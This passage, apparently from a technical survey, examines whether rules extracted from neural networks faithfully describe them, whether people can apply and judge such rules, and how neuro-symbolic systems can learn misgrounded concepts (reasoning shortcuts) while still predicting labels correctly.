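The method's running time grows exponentially with the number of inputs a unit uses. The method also works only for the AND units, because the OR units take in the AND units' outputs, which need not be exactly 1 or −1. In one example, two AND units output −0.52 and 0.54, and the OR unit above them outputs 0.17, which counts as true. Rounding the AND units' outputs to −1 and 1 changes the OR unit's output to −0.70, which counts as false. The trained model's output depended on the in-between values, which are left out of rules that treat each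 unit as either true or false.

### Rules read off soft scores

Other systems learn rules about relationships, such as "a parent's brother is an uncle", from a knowledge graph, a collection of facts that each link two entities. Neural LP, introduced in *Differentiable Learning of Logical Rules for Knowledge Base Reasoning* (2017), was an influential early example. The paper offers techniques for "visualizing" the model as logical rules, a more modest aim than proving that the rules and the model are equivalent.

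In systems of this kind, a rule is a chain of relations. The model gives every relation a weight at each step of the chain, and a rule's confidence is the product of the weights along it. Suppose there are two correct rules for a man's brother-in-law: his wife's brother and his sister's husband. The model has to put weight on "wife" and "sister" at the first step and on "brother" and "husband" at the second. If each weight is 0.5, both rules have a confidence of 0.25, but so do "his wife's husband" and "his sister's brother", which are wrong. Whatever the weights, the confidences of the two wrong rules multiply to the same number as those of the two right ones, so at least one wrong rule has at least as much confidence as the weaker right one.

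Sadeghian, Armandpour and colleagues (2019) proved a general version of this in *DRUM*. If a knowledge graph supports only two three-step rules, and they have no relations in common, a model that learns both also learns at least two wrong rules, each with at least as much confidence as the weaker correct rule. Neural LP has this limitation for rules of the maximum length. In a dataset of family relationships, its second most confident rule for "son" was that if B is A's brother, B is A's son.

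DRUM uses several separate sets of weights and adds up their results. Each set can hold one rule, so with enough sets the model can represent any list of rules with any confidences. This proves that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them.

Sadeghian and colleagues gave two computer science students the rules that Neural LP and DRUM had learned for several family relationships, sorted by confidence. The students did not know which system had produced which list, and marked the first rule in each that they thought was wrong. For "father", two correct rules came before the first error in Neural LP's list and five in DRUM's. For "sister", the figures were three and ten, and for "uncle", both figures were six.

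This test is small, and it measures whether the rules are true of families, not whether they describe the model accurately. The rule that brothers are sons is false of families, but it correctly describes the model, because Neural LP adds to B's score as A's son when B is A's brother.

The rules also misrepresent how the model scores a pair of entities. The model counts the paths that connect the pair, weights each path by the confidence of its rule, and adds up the weights. Ten paths under a rule with confidence 0.1 therefore count as much as one path under a rule with confidence 1. In *GLIDR*, Johnson, Kerce and Fekri (2025) give this counting and the mixing of different chains as reasons why it is hard to extract rules that reflect how Neural LP and DRUM behave.

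*Faithful Approaches to Rule Learning* (Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and Motik, 2022) says that researchers often claim "without justification" that extracted rules approximate or explain a model, and judge the rules by looking through them. Logicians would instead ask whether the rules are *sound* (the model predicts everything that follows from them) and *complete* (everything the model predicts follows from them). *Faithful Rule Extraction for Differentiable Rule Learning Models* (Wang, Tena Cucala and colleagues, 2024) notes that many extraction methods offer no formal guarantees, and that this is especially worrying when safety or legal compliance is at stake.

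Path counting makes soundness and completeness hard to achieve. Suppose the model predicts a fact whenever its score reaches 0.5. A rule with confidence 0.1 then leads to a prediction if there are five or more paths, but not if there is only one. Including the rule makes the extracted set unsound, but omitting it makes the set incomplete unless other rules cover the same cases.

Johnson and colleagues built GLIDR, which tracks the entities that could fill each place in a rule instead of counting paths, and whose rules can branch and loop. They also measured how much performance the extracted rules retain. The published scores they list for other differentiable rule learners all come from the soft models, which have fractional weights, and not from the rules that people would read.

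The measure was how often the system ranked the correct entity first among possible answers to a question. On family relationships, this fell from 93.2% for the soft model to 68.4% for the extracted rules. It fell from 73.5% to 61.7% on kinship terms from an Aboriginal community in central Australia, and from 87.8% to 71.2% on medical concepts. The rules and the model must therefore rank the answers differently for at least 24.8% of the family questions.

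Under one of the extracted rules, X is Y's niece if X is the niece of some Z, Y is X's aunt or uncle, and Y is Z's brother. Only uncles can satisfy this rule, even though it mentions aunts, because Y has to be Z's brother. Johnson and colleagues think that the soft model split its weight between a rule for uncles and a rule for aunts.

### Rules as claims about every input

All of these scores come from samples. Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, instead treats a rule as a claim that the network's output fits the conclusion for every possible input that meets the conditions. A single exception refutes the rule, even if no dataset contains anything like it.

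Wurm proves that checking such rules is co-NP-complete for ReLU networks, whose hidden units output their total input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Roughly, this means an exception is easy to confirm once found, but no known method can always establish quickly that there are none. The proof starts from a logical puzzle, a list of requirements such as "A or B or not C". Wurm constructs a network whose output can reach 1 only if some choice of true and false values meets every requirement. The rule "if all inputs are between 0 and 1, then the output is below 1" then holds exactly when the puzzle has no solution. A fast method for checking rules would therefore also solve all such puzzles quickly, and computer scientists have looked for a way to do that for decades.

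The proof also suggests how to check a rule when the network is small. For any input, each ReLU unit is either on or off. Once the pattern of on and off units is fixed, the network is linear, and a computer can easily work out whether that pattern allows an exception to the rule. But k units can have up to 2^k patterns, which is too many to check in a large network.

A problem that is hard in the worst case can still be manageable for a particular network. Wurm knows of no earlier attempt to verify extracted rules, but the rules Thrun extracted from his robot-arm network came with proofs. For larger networks, high fidelity on a sample is usually the best evidence available, and it does not rule out exceptions on other inputs.

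Wurm also defines two properties of a whole rule set. It is *consistent* if some network could satisfy all the rules, and *exhaustive* if the rules allow at most one output for each input. The rules for the made-up problem are both, if the default counts as a rule for all remaining inputs. Without the default, they would still be consistent but not exhaustive, because nothing would determine the output when fewer than two of x1, x2 and x3 are 1. Adding the accidental rule on x4, x5 and x6 to the full set would make it inconsistent, because the output would have to be both positive and negative when only those three attributes are 1.

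Neither definition refers to a particular network, so a consistent and exhaustive rule set can still describe a different network from the one someone wants to understand.

Wurm shows that, for ReLU networks with real-valued inputs and numerical outputs, a finite set of ordinary if-then rules can be both consistent and exhaustive only if the output is constant. If the output varies, there is a small region where it slopes and where each rule applies either everywhere or nowhere. We can bend the function slightly inside that region, using only output values that already occur there, without breaking any rule, so the rules fit more than one function. This result applies to numerical scores, but not necessarily to decisions based on them. For example, Craven's three rules completely determine when his output unit switches on.

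### Changing the network to test a rule

Rules can match a network on every input and still not describe how it reaches its outputs. A single unit can solve the made-up problem by adding x1, x2 and x3 and switching on when the total exceeds 1.5. The three positive rules and the default give the same answers as this unit on all 1,024 possible inputs, but no part of the network corresponds to any one rule. This matters to someone who wants to know which part of the network to repair, but not to someone who only wants to predict the output.

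Researchers can test a claim about the inside of a network by changing something there and checking whether the output responds as it should if the claim is true. Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* with three networks that take in a table of labelled rows and predict the label of a new row without further training. All three were 85% to 86% accurate, but one was best described by a different kind of rule from the other two.

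For TabPFNv2 and Mitra, the rule is a weighted vote among the labelled rows. Each row counts towards its own label in proportion to the "attention" it receives from the new row at a late layer, a measure of how strongly the network draws on that labelled row. For the third model, TabICLv2, the rule averages the network's internal representations of each class and picks the class whose average is closest to the new row. Applying the voting rule to TabICLv2 cut accuracy by about 40 percentage points.

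These aren't if-then rules, but the tests that Biloš and colleagues set for them would suit if-then rules too. They call a rule a faithful surrogate for a model if:

- its predicted probabilities have a correlation of at least 0.85 with the model's
- its accuracy is within three percentage points of the model's
- it usually picks the same class as the model, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of at least 0.8
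- it survives an intervention that preserves only the components of the model that the rule names.

The rules passed all four tests on 40 of 49 datasets for TabPFNv2 and on 43 for TabICLv2. Mitra's rule failed because its accuracy was 4.5 points below the model's. The cut-offs are conventional, and an average can hide variation between datasets. For example, across all 49 datasets, the vote's accuracy averaged 5.0 points below TabPFNv2's, a wider gap than Mitra's.

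The last test is the hardest to pass by coincidence. For the rule "if x1 and x2, then positive", it would involve holding x1 and x2 at 1 while scrambling the other eight attributes. If the network's output changes, it depends on at least one attribute that the rule leaves out.

The main intervention that Biloš and colleagues report on TabPFNv2 disables the attention pattern that the rule describes. When they made the attention at layer 9 equal for all rows, accuracy fell from 0.87 to 0.49, no better than always guessing the most common class. This shows that the pattern is necessary, but not that it is sufficient. They accept that later parts of the network may contribute when there are many classes.

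Disabling tests can also make a correct rule look wrong. If x1, x2 and x3 are all 1, setting x1 to 0 doesn't change the right answer, because the rule on x2 and x3 still applies. A disabling test of the rule on x1 and x2 therefore has to keep x3 at 0.

Biloš and colleagues say that their rules are "not claims about internal computation" but simple descriptions of behaviour that can turn out to be wrong. These descriptions lead to predictions about unfamiliar inputs. For example, if TabPFNv2 uses voting, false labels on the rows closest to all the others should be especially damaging. Such labels cut its accuracy by 3.7 points and hurt it more than a conventional network trained on the same corrupted data. But they also cut TabICLv2's accuracy by 3.3 points, so the result isn't evidence for voting in particular.

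Trieu and Son's rules refer to hidden units, so the same kind of test could be applied to them. Trieu and Son ranked the hidden units of a 128-unit network by how often each appeared in the rules and found that only a few mattered much. They then trained a new network with 10 hidden units, which was just as accurate. This shows that the task doesn't need 128 units. To show that the rules had identified the units the original network depended on, they would have had to switch off the other units in that network.

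### What would settle the question

Rules need to be checked against the network only if they describe it rather than replace it. The best way to check them depends largely on how many possible inputs there are. For the made-up problem, a computer can quickly run all 1,024 inputs through a network and a rule set to see whether their outputs always match. With 100 binary attributes there would be about 10^30 inputs, too many to run, so someone would have to prove that the outputs match or search for inputs where they differ.

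*Learning Horn envelopes via queries from language models* (2024) describes such a search in terms of two kinds of query. A membership query asks how the network classifies a given input, and an equivalence query asks whether a proposed formula matches the network. In the standard version of this method, if the formula doesn't match, the learner receives a counterexample and uses it to correct the formula. Membership queries take little compute because they only require running the network. Answering an equivalence query exactly means checking a claim about all inputs, which raises the difficulty that Wurm describes.

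When researchers can't prove fidelity, they can test it on as many samples as they like, because the network itself provides the outputs for comparison. If a rule set disagreed with the network on 0.3% of inputs, 1,000 random tests would show no mismatch only about 5% of the time. But the tests cover only the kind of input they sample, so they can't detect a rule that uses x4 in place of x1 when the two are always equal in the data.

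It also helps to measure each rule's fidelity on the samples to which it applies. A rule with seven conditions on binary attributes applies to one random input in 128. If that rule always mispredicted the network's output and the other rules were always right, the whole set would still have 99.2% fidelity.

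## Can people use the rules, and do they read the counts correctly?

Even if a rule set matches a network on every input, someone still has to read it. A reader may want to apply a rule to new cases or decide whether to believe it. Few experiments have tested how well people do either task, and most tested only one of the two. Their rules mostly came from symbolic learning programs rather than neural networks, but the source matters little here because an if-then rule looks the same to the reader wherever it came from.

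### Applying rules to new cases

In *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues modelled their test of comprehensibility on school reading tests, in which pupils read a passage and then answer questions about it. A group of people briefly study a set of rules, then classify new, randomly chosen cases without looking at the rules again. The paper defines the rules' comprehensibility for that group as the group's average accuracy on these cases.

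In the first experiment, 78 cognitive science students at the University of Osnabrück studied a family tree and rules for four relations: grandfather, grandparent, great-grandparent and ancestor. All had taken a course in Prolog, a programming language whose programs consist of logical rules. The rules called each relation only "p". For example, one rule for grandparent was that p holds between X and Y if X is the father of some Z and Z is the mother of Y. The students then answered seven questions about each relation, such as whether p holds between John and Sam. The rules appeared again beside at least the first question, so the test was somewhat easier than the definition implies.

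Some students saw the words "father" and "mother" and ordinary first names. The others saw q1 and q2 instead of the two words, and two-letter codes instead of the first names. Students did better with the familiar words on all four relations, but the difference was statistically significant only for grandfather, where it was about 1.5 points out of 7.

The students also had to say what p meant. Those who got it right scored higher on the questions:

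| Relation | Students who named it correctly | Their mean score (out of 7) | Mean score of those who named it wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 28 | 6.68 | 5.15 |
| Grandparent | 50 | 6.56 | 5.04 |
| Great-grandparent | 54 | 6.76 | 5.78 |
| Ancestor | 32 | 5.75 | 3.08 |

Students who had to name the relation before answering the questions did not generally do better than those who named it afterwards, so finding a name may not help people apply the rules. Perhaps students who understand the rules can also name the relation. Students who misnamed one of the first three relations still answered more than five of the seven questions correctly on average, so people can follow rules fairly well without knowing what they are about.

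The ancestor rules are short but recursive, defining an ancestor as a parent or a parent of an ancestor. Every student also saw them last, so tiredness may have lowered the scores. As printed, one of the two versions of the grandfather rules describes any parent of a father, which includes grandmothers. If students saw that version, it would help explain why only 28 of them named the relation correctly.

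The second experiment tested Michie's ultra-strong criterion, under which people must do better with the learned rules than with the data alone. Muggleton and colleagues disguised the grandparent relation as chemistry. Students read 21 observations about two kinds of reaction between substances, and ten test results showing which pairs of substances reacted exothermically (gave off heat) and which did not. Metagol, a program that learns logical rules from examples, had found four rules. Under these rules, a pair is exothermic if two reactions in a row, of either kind, lead from the first substance to the second.

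Of the 43 students, 22 first tried to work out the rules for themselves. Thirteen wrote something down, and one got it right. The other 21 in this group averaged 1.76 out of 7 on new cases, then 5.24 on an equivalent test after seeing Metagol's rules. The remaining 21 students did an unrelated task before seeing the rules, and averaged 4.33. Since they had no practice, practice can't explain most of the first group's improvement.

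The score of 1.76 may understate what the students had learned from the data. Five of the seven questions offered a choice of "true", "false" and "don't know", and guessing between "true" and "false" would get 2.5 of them right on average, so many students presumably chose "don't know". Both later scores are still well above 2.5, and Muggleton and colleagues call the result the first demonstration of Michie's criterion. Their participants had a good background in logic and their rules were correct, so the result might be different for lay readers or for rules with mistakes.

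### Explanations that help and explanations that harm

Correct rules can also make people worse at a task. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, measured the effect of an explanation as

(mean accuracy with the explanation) − (mean accuracy after learning from examples alone),

so a negative number means that the explanation did harm. They used the Island Game, which is noughts and crosses in disguise. The board has three islands with three territories each, and a player wins by holding a whole island or three copies of the same resource. The disguise was necessary because many adults already play the original game well. In three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses, the researchers had found no consistent effect.

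A program called MIPlain learned a winning strategy as logical rules, and the researchers turned the rules into text and pictures. From 90 people on an online work platform, they selected 58 with middling scores on a first test and divided them at random into two groups of 29. Both groups practised on positions and saw the right answers, and one group also saw explanations. The effect depended on how many moves away the win was:

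- For wins in one move, the explanations made no detectable difference.
- For wins in two moves, they helped (p = 0.028, meaning that a difference this large would arise by chance less than 3% of the time if explanations had no effect). The rule is to make a move that gives you two "pairs" and leaves your opponent with none. A pair is two-thirds of a winning combination with the last place free, and the opponent can block only one pair at a time.
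- For wins in three moves, the scores of the group with explanations fell after they had seen them (p = 0.005). This strategy takes seven rules when written out in full.

Ai and colleagues explain the pattern with what they call a cognitive window. They suggest that an explanation does harm if learning it means searching through too many possible rule sets, and that it brings no benefit if following the rules takes as much mental effort as solving the problem directly. Their formula for the first limit is

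(m · k^(1 + j))^n,

where n is the largest number of rules that the group can take in, m is the number of templates a rule can follow, k is the number of basic terms, and j is the largest number of conditions in a rule. In the Island Game, m is 4, k is 2 and j is 2, so each extra rule multiplies the possibilities by 32. The online participants' written descriptions of their own strategies suggested a limit of two rules, or 1,024 possibilities. Seven rules give about 34 billion.

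The experiment illustrates the theory more than it tests it, because the limit of two rules came from the same pool of people whose scores fell. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) keeps the theory and links it to Michie's "human window", the class of programs that balance memory and calculation well enough for people to understand them.

In a newer trial, *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) found no general benefit from explanations. They taught people to find faults in electrical circuits with as few tests as possible. The best first test divides the possible faults in half. With eight possible faults, splitting them four and four provides one bit of information, while separating one from the other seven provides 0.54 bits. A program learned this strategy as logical rules, and language models turned the rules into plain English.

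Of the 144 participants in the analysis, 40 learned from practice alone, 62 also saw the language models' explanations, and 42 saw shorter explanations by human experts. Everyone then chose first tests for new circuits and for two related problems: finding a blockage in a system of pipes and finding a number in an ordered list. The three groups did not differ significantly on any of these tasks.

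With groups of 40 and 62, a simple comparison would miss a real benefit of half a standard deviation about 30% of the time, so this result isn't strong evidence that the explanations were useless. Among the 56 people who did well on their first item, the experts' explanations improved performance on circuits by about one standard deviation over practice alone, while the language models' explanations did not help. That comparison was exploratory, so another trial would have to confirm it.

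Before the trial, Ai and colleagues had language models grade explanations, and the models gave machine-written ones higher grades than templates people had written for earlier studies. These grades did not predict what participants learned. The researchers suspect that the machine-written explanations were too long for the task, whereas the experts' explanations were brief and kept to the main decision rule. The language models dated from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may write better explanations.

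### Which rules people find plausible

None of these trials measured whether people believed the rules. Fürnkranz and colleagues studied this, but did not have participants apply the rules. Over five experiments, they collected 2,958 judgments from 390 online workers in the United States, Britain and Canada. In the first experiment, workers compared a shorter rule with a longer one and rated on a five-point scale which was more plausible. In most pairs, the two rules had similar coverage and satisfaction ratios, and the workers did not see the counts.

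In one pair, the short rule was that a mushroom is edible if it smells of anise. The long rule was that it is edible if it has broad gills, a smooth stalk above the ring, a single ring and a brown spore print. Fürnkranz and colleagues chose subjects that lay people could understand but not reliably judge, so that the workers had to rely on common sense.

| Subject | Pairs of rules | Judgments | Correlation between length and plausibility |
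|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic accidents by country | 80 | 408 | 0.05 |
| Quality of living in cities | 36 | 184 | 0.20 |
| Film ratings | 32 | 160 | −0.01 |
| Mushrooms | 10 | 250 | 0.37 |

The correlation is Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 to 1 and is positive here if workers favoured longer rules. Only the figures for cities and mushrooms differ significantly from zero.

People may prefer longer rules because they misread "and". Someone who invites "friends and colleagues" to a party doesn't mean only people who are both. A worker who reads a rule this way will think each extra condition makes it apply to more cases, when it applies to fewer. The entry quiz in the second experiment therefore included rules whose conditions could not all be true at once. The failure rate rose from 11% to 31% for cities and from 13% to 44% for mushrooms. Among the workers who passed, the preference for longer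 rules disappeared for cities (−0.03) but not for mushrooms (0.28). A harder quiz also removes careless workers, so a better grasp of "and" may not be the only reason for the change.

Fürnkranz and colleagues also relate the preference for longer rules to the conjunction fallacy. In an experiment, Tversky and Kahneman described a woman called Linda who had studied philosophy and cared about social justice. 85% of participants thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which can't be right because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

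An extra condition in the body makes a rule apply to fewer samples, but it can make the head either more or less likely to be true on those samples, so preferring the longer of two rules is not necessarily a mistake. In the made-up problem, the rule "if x1 = 1, then positive" has a satisfaction ratio of 75%, and adding the condition x2 = 1 raises it to 100%.

### How people read coverage figures

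In the third experiment, Fürnkranz and colleagues showed workers the counts as well. They used the film rules, because these differed most in coverage and satisfaction ratio. One pair looked like this:

| Rule | Films covered | Films the rule got right | Satisfaction ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the film is in English, its rating is bad | 995 | 518 | 52% |
| If the film is in English and came out in 2010, its rating is bad | 55 | 29 | 53% |

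The second rule has a slightly higher satisfaction ratio, but if one of its 29 badly rated films had been rated well, the ratio would have been 51%, lower than the first rule's. The same change would lower the first rule's ratio by only 0.1 percentage points, so the first rule's 52% is much more reliable than the second rule's 53%. The text beside the rules did not include the base rate, so workers could not tell whether either rule was better than calling every film bad.

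Forty workers made 160 judgments on 32 such pairs. A rule's plausibility correlated significantly with its satisfaction ratio (0.24) but not with its support (−0.08), a data-mining term for the number of samples that back a rule. Another 40 workers had judged the same pairs without seeing the figures, and neither correlation was significantly different from zero (0.00 for the satisfaction ratio and −0.07 for support). Seeing the figures made workers favour rules with higher percentages, but it did not noticeably make them favour rules based on more films.

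Psychologists call this *insensitivity to sample size*. People give too much importance to the strength of the evidence, here the percentage, and too little to its weight, here the number of films. However, the experiment was small and can't exclude a modest influence of support. The analysis also treats the 160 judgments as independent, even though each worker made about four. The workers were judging plausibility and were told they did not need to check whether the rules were correct. They might have paid more attention to the number of films if they had had to bet on new ones.

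In the made-up problem, someone with the same habit of looking only at the percentages couldn't tell the true rule on x1 and x2 from the accidental rule on x4, x5 and x6. Only their coverage differs, and that is the kind of figure the workers seem to have ignored.

Fürnkranz and colleagues point out that longer rules tend to have higher satisfaction ratios and lower support, because they can fit the data more closely. Readers who go by percentages will therefore tend to choose longer rules, including those that fit only a handful of samples. A designer could instead print a more cautious estimate that falls as the number of samples shrinks, so that readers don't have to combine the two figures themselves.

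### Why studies of model size disagree

Studies of user performance tend to find that larger models are harder to use. Huysmans and colleagues (2011), in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule*, found that people answered questions about larger models less accurately, more slowly and less confidently, although the effect was weaker in parts of the study. Piltaver and colleagues (2016), in *What makes classification trees comprehensible*, found a clear relationship between a decision tree's complexity and how hard it is to use. But they warn against equating comprehensibility with size, since this could lead to models too simple to be accurate or comprehensible.

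Researchers who ask for opinions get more varied answers. Fürnkranz and colleagues describe a 2011 study in which Allahyari and Lavesson asked 100 students to compare pairs of models. The students found larger models easier to understand on a dataset about labour, which they could be expected to know something about, but preferred smaller models on a dataset about contact lenses, which was probably unfamiliar. In an earlier study, Kononenko found that medical experts rejected a decision-tree program's rules as too short and preferred explanations that listed every attribute as evidence for or against the conclusion.

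These results are compatible if the effect of size depends on the task and on what the reader already knows. When people apply a model, they have to work through its conditions, so each extra condition takes time and adds a chance of error. Judging a model involves comparing it with what one knows. An expert may recognise the extra conditions as relevant, while a novice just has more to read. But the studies used different people, models and tasks, so they don't test this explanation directly. The mushroom result also doesn't fit it well, because workers with no special knowledge of mushrooms had the strongest preference for long rules.

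Prior knowledge can also distort tests of how well people use rules. In a pilot study for *An Exploration And Validation of Visual Factors in Understanding Classification Rule Sets*, Yuan, Nov and Bertini (2021) found that people could answer questions about diabetes rules by intuition, with little attention to the rules. For the main experiment, they therefore renamed attributes such as age and body-mass index after minerals such as magnesium and calcium. They asked 338 people questions about a set of 18 rules over eight attributes. On questions about what the rules predicted, accuracy was close to 100% in all four layouts, but speed differed greatly. People who saw ordinary text averaged more than 40 seconds per question, while those who saw a table with one column per attribute averaged less than 30.

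Whether rules are ordered may matter more than how many there are. Wang (2017), in *Multi-Value Rule Sets*, asked 66 students to predict credit-card defaults with five kinds of rule-based model, two cases for each. Students were generally faster with the smaller models but least accurate with ordered rule lists, even though these had an average of 15 conditions, compared with 23 and 35 for two of the other kinds. Wang suggests that the "else-if" structure made the lists harder to understand. Students did best with Wang's own design, which allows several values in one condition, such as "state is California, Texas, Arizona or Oregon".

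New terms can also make a rule set shorter. In Muggleton and colleagues' first experiment, adding a term that meant "parent" cut the great-grandparent rules from eight to three. The added term seemed to help only when students saw the unfamiliar symbols and did not have to name the relation until after the questions, and even then the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09).

Fürnkranz's *Towards Interpretable Rule Learning* gives a more extreme example. An ordinary rule set needs 512 rules with ten conditions each to recognise whether the number of 1s among ten attributes is even. With intermediate concepts, the number of rules grows only in proportion to the number of attributes. But the shorter rule set can make a single decision harder to understand, because the reader has to understand all the intermediate concepts instead of reading just one of the 512 rules.

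### A trial for a new rule learner

To find out whether people can use the rules a neural system outputs, a trial would have to test separately whether they can apply the rules and whether they believe them. Ideally, the participants would be the people who will use the system.

To test whether people can apply the rules, the researchers could randomly divide participants into two groups. One group would study only the training samples, and the other would study the same samples and the rules. The researchers would then take the materials away and ask everyone to label new samples. If the group with the rules made fewer mistakes, the system would meet Michie's criterion. The researchers could also compare that group's answers with what the rules predict. Someone who had studied the accidental rule might follow it perfectly and still get only half the labels right, and the comparison would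 show that the errors came from the rule. If the rules describe a network instead of replacing it, participants should also predict the network's output.

To test how much people believe the rules, the researchers could mix sound rules with accidental ones and ask participants how many of the next 100 applicable samples each rule would get right, and how far off that estimate might be. They should also vary the counts without changing the rule, for example by showing some people 9 out of 10 and others 900 out of 1,000. People who understand sample size should give a narrower range for the larger count. Keeping the rule the same avoids a weakness of the film experiment, in which the rules differed in wording as well as counts.

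The researchers should choose the main comparison before they collect data, as Ai and colleagues did for the circuit trial. They would need about 64 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a benefit of half a standard deviation. None of the trials described here that compared explanations with unaided learning had groups that large.

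## Do the symbols in the rules mean what their names say?

A rule can mislead people who apply it correctly if its symbols don't mean what their names suggest. This can happen when a neural network produces the symbols from a photograph or text. The training data usually contain only the inputs and the final labels, so training favours any set of symbols from which the rules derive the right labels. The intended symbols are often just one of these sets.

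### Two symbols learned backwards

Take a panel with two lamps, a and b. A photograph of the panel is positive if exactly one lamp is lit. A network looks at the photograph and outputs the symbols a and b, each true or false, and four rules give the answer:

- if a and not b, then positive
- if b and not a, then positive
- if a and b, then negative
- if neither a nor b, then negative

Suppose that the network has learned both symbols inverted, so it outputs "a" when lamp a is dark.

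| Lamps that are lit | Symbols the network outputs | Prediction | True label |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | a and b | negative | negative |
| only a | b | positive | positive |
| only b | a | positive | positive |
| both | neither | negative | negative |

With 40 photographs, ten for each row, every rule applies to ten photographs and holds on all ten. A network that read the lamps correctly would produce the same counts. But when only lamp a is lit, this system's explanation for its answer is that only lamp b is lit.

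More photographs would not reveal the inversion. The counts of applicable and satisfied samples depend only on the network's symbols and the true labels, and neither records which lamps were lit. Inverting both symbols never changes whether exactly one of them is true, so the satisfaction ratios stay at 100% on any training, validation or test set. Someone could suspect the inversion only by knowing something about the lamps themselves. For example, if lamp a was lit in 90% of the photographs, it would be odd for the network to output "a" in only 10% of them.

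### Reasoning shortcuts

An early paper on the problem, *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023), calls such cases *reasoning shortcuts*. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, define a reasoning shortcut as a situation in which a system predicts labels accurately, and in line with its rules, while grounding its concepts incorrectly. ("Concept" is the usual word in this literature for what a symbol stands for.)

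One of their examples is a car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. Both require the same action, so the network can label every pedestrian a "red light" and the car will still stop. The mistake becomes dangerous if someone reuses the network in an ambulance whose rules allow it to cross red lights in an emergency. It also undermines formal proofs like those of Debot and colleagues, which cover the step from concepts to answer but not whether the encoder got the concepts right.

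*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) analyses shortcuts as unintended optima, solutions that training has no reason to reject. Let g be the true combination of concepts in an input, α(g) the combination that the network outputs, and β the function by which the rules turn a combination into a label. The labels come out right whenever

β(α(g)) = β(g) for every combination g in the training data.

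A correct network has α(g) = g. Any other α that meets the condition is a shortcut, and in small problems we can count the shortcuts. In the two-lamp problem, two combinations are positive and two are negative. A network that takes in the whole panel can map each combination to either of the two with the same label. That gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possibilities, one correct and 15 shortcuts. If the network instead has to read each lamp separately and in the same way, it can only read the lamps correctly, invert them, call them all lit, or call them all dark. The last two would make every prediction negative, so inversion is the only shortcut.

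### When labels and rules fix the symbols

Whether shortcuts exist depends on the rules, the training data, the network's design and what else the training rewards. Marconato and colleagues describe a theorem about networks that read each of an input's k parts in the same way. Suppose that inputs whose parts all have the same value get a different label for each value. Then the error on concepts is at most proportional to the k-th root of the error on labels, once that error is small. Without this condition, the network can get every label right and every concept wrong. The rule "exactly one of two" does not meet the condition because two lit lamps and two dark lamps are both negative.

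The rules in the made-up problem pass this test, because three lit lamps are positive and three dark ones are negative. A network that inverted x1, x2 and x3 would get every label wrong. But if the network processes the whole panel at once, it can swap x1 with x2 without getting any label wrong, and there are 4⁸ − 1 = 65,535 shortcuts in total for the three lamps. If it has separate parameters for each lamp, the labels also provide no information about x4 to x10.

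*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules. Some rules treat two symbols alike, so they can be swapped. Others involve arithmetic that wraps around, as on a clock, so every value can shift by the same amount. The inverted lamps are one such shift, because "exactly one of a and b" is addition in which 1 + 1 = 0, and adding 1 to both symbols leaves the sum unchanged.

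A shortcut only has to work on the combinations that occur in the training data. Marconato and colleagues imagine a network that learns to read handwritten digits from just two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. It could read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4, and still get both sums right. Adding 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 removes every shortcut if the network reads each digit separately. The sum 5 + 5 = 10 forces the network to read 5 correctly, so 4 + 5 = 9 then determines 4, 5 + 3 = 8 determines 3, and 3 + 2 = 5 determines 2.

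Researchers can look for shortcuts before training a model. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) introduces rsbench, a set of test problems with a program that counts shortcuts. For the rule "all three symbols are true", the program finds six ways to assign the symbols, one for each possible order. For "an odd number of the three symbols are true", it finds 24, because inverting any two symbols also preserves the label. Both counts include the correct assignment. With only one training example, the second count rises to 192.

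All these counts assume that the rules are given. A system that also learns its rules can go wrong in more ways, which Marconato and colleagues call *joint* reasoning shortcuts. Suppose the two-lamp network inverts only a. The original rules would now get every label wrong, but a rule learner can instead learn "if a and b, then positive" and "if neither a nor b, then positive". Both rules hold on ten samples out of ten, and a reader would conclude that a panel is positive when its lamps match, which is the opposite of the truth. The made-up problem also loses its protection against inversion, because the learner can put "not" in front of every condition.

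### Concept accuracy beside label accuracy

The rsbench paper measures how often this happens by training systems mostly on labels and then checking their concepts against annotations. The table shows F1 scores for two of the five systems tested. DeepProbLog combines a network with fixed rules and probabilistic logic. A concept bottleneck model predicts named concepts and then computes the label from them. The one tested here computes the label with a simple learned layer, and it also received concept labels for some examples.

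| Task | DeepProbLog: labels | DeepProbLog: concepts | Bottleneck model: labels | Bottleneck model: concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of two handwritten digits | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.89 | 0.44 |
| Patterns of coloured shapes | 0.87 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.59 |
| Computer-generated traffic scenes | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.61 |

On the first task, DeepProbLog predicted most sums correctly but misread almost all the digits, using only about half of the ten digit symbols. When the researchers switched the traffic task to the ambulance's rules, its label score fell from 0.80 to 0.62.

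The benchmark's designers chose tasks that allow shortcuts. In the digit task, for instance, the two digits in each training example are either both even or both odd, which leaves out many informative sums. The scores therefore show how poor grounding can be when a model predicts labels accurately, but not how common the problem is in practice. Marconato and colleagues say its frequency in real applications is hard to gauge, though it has appeared in many published experiments.

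Something similar can happen without training on a fixed set of rules. Marconato and colleagues cite work by Stein and colleagues in which language models were asked to produce both the symbols and a program that uses them. The models reached accurate answers using badly grounded symbols.

### Finding and removing shortcuts

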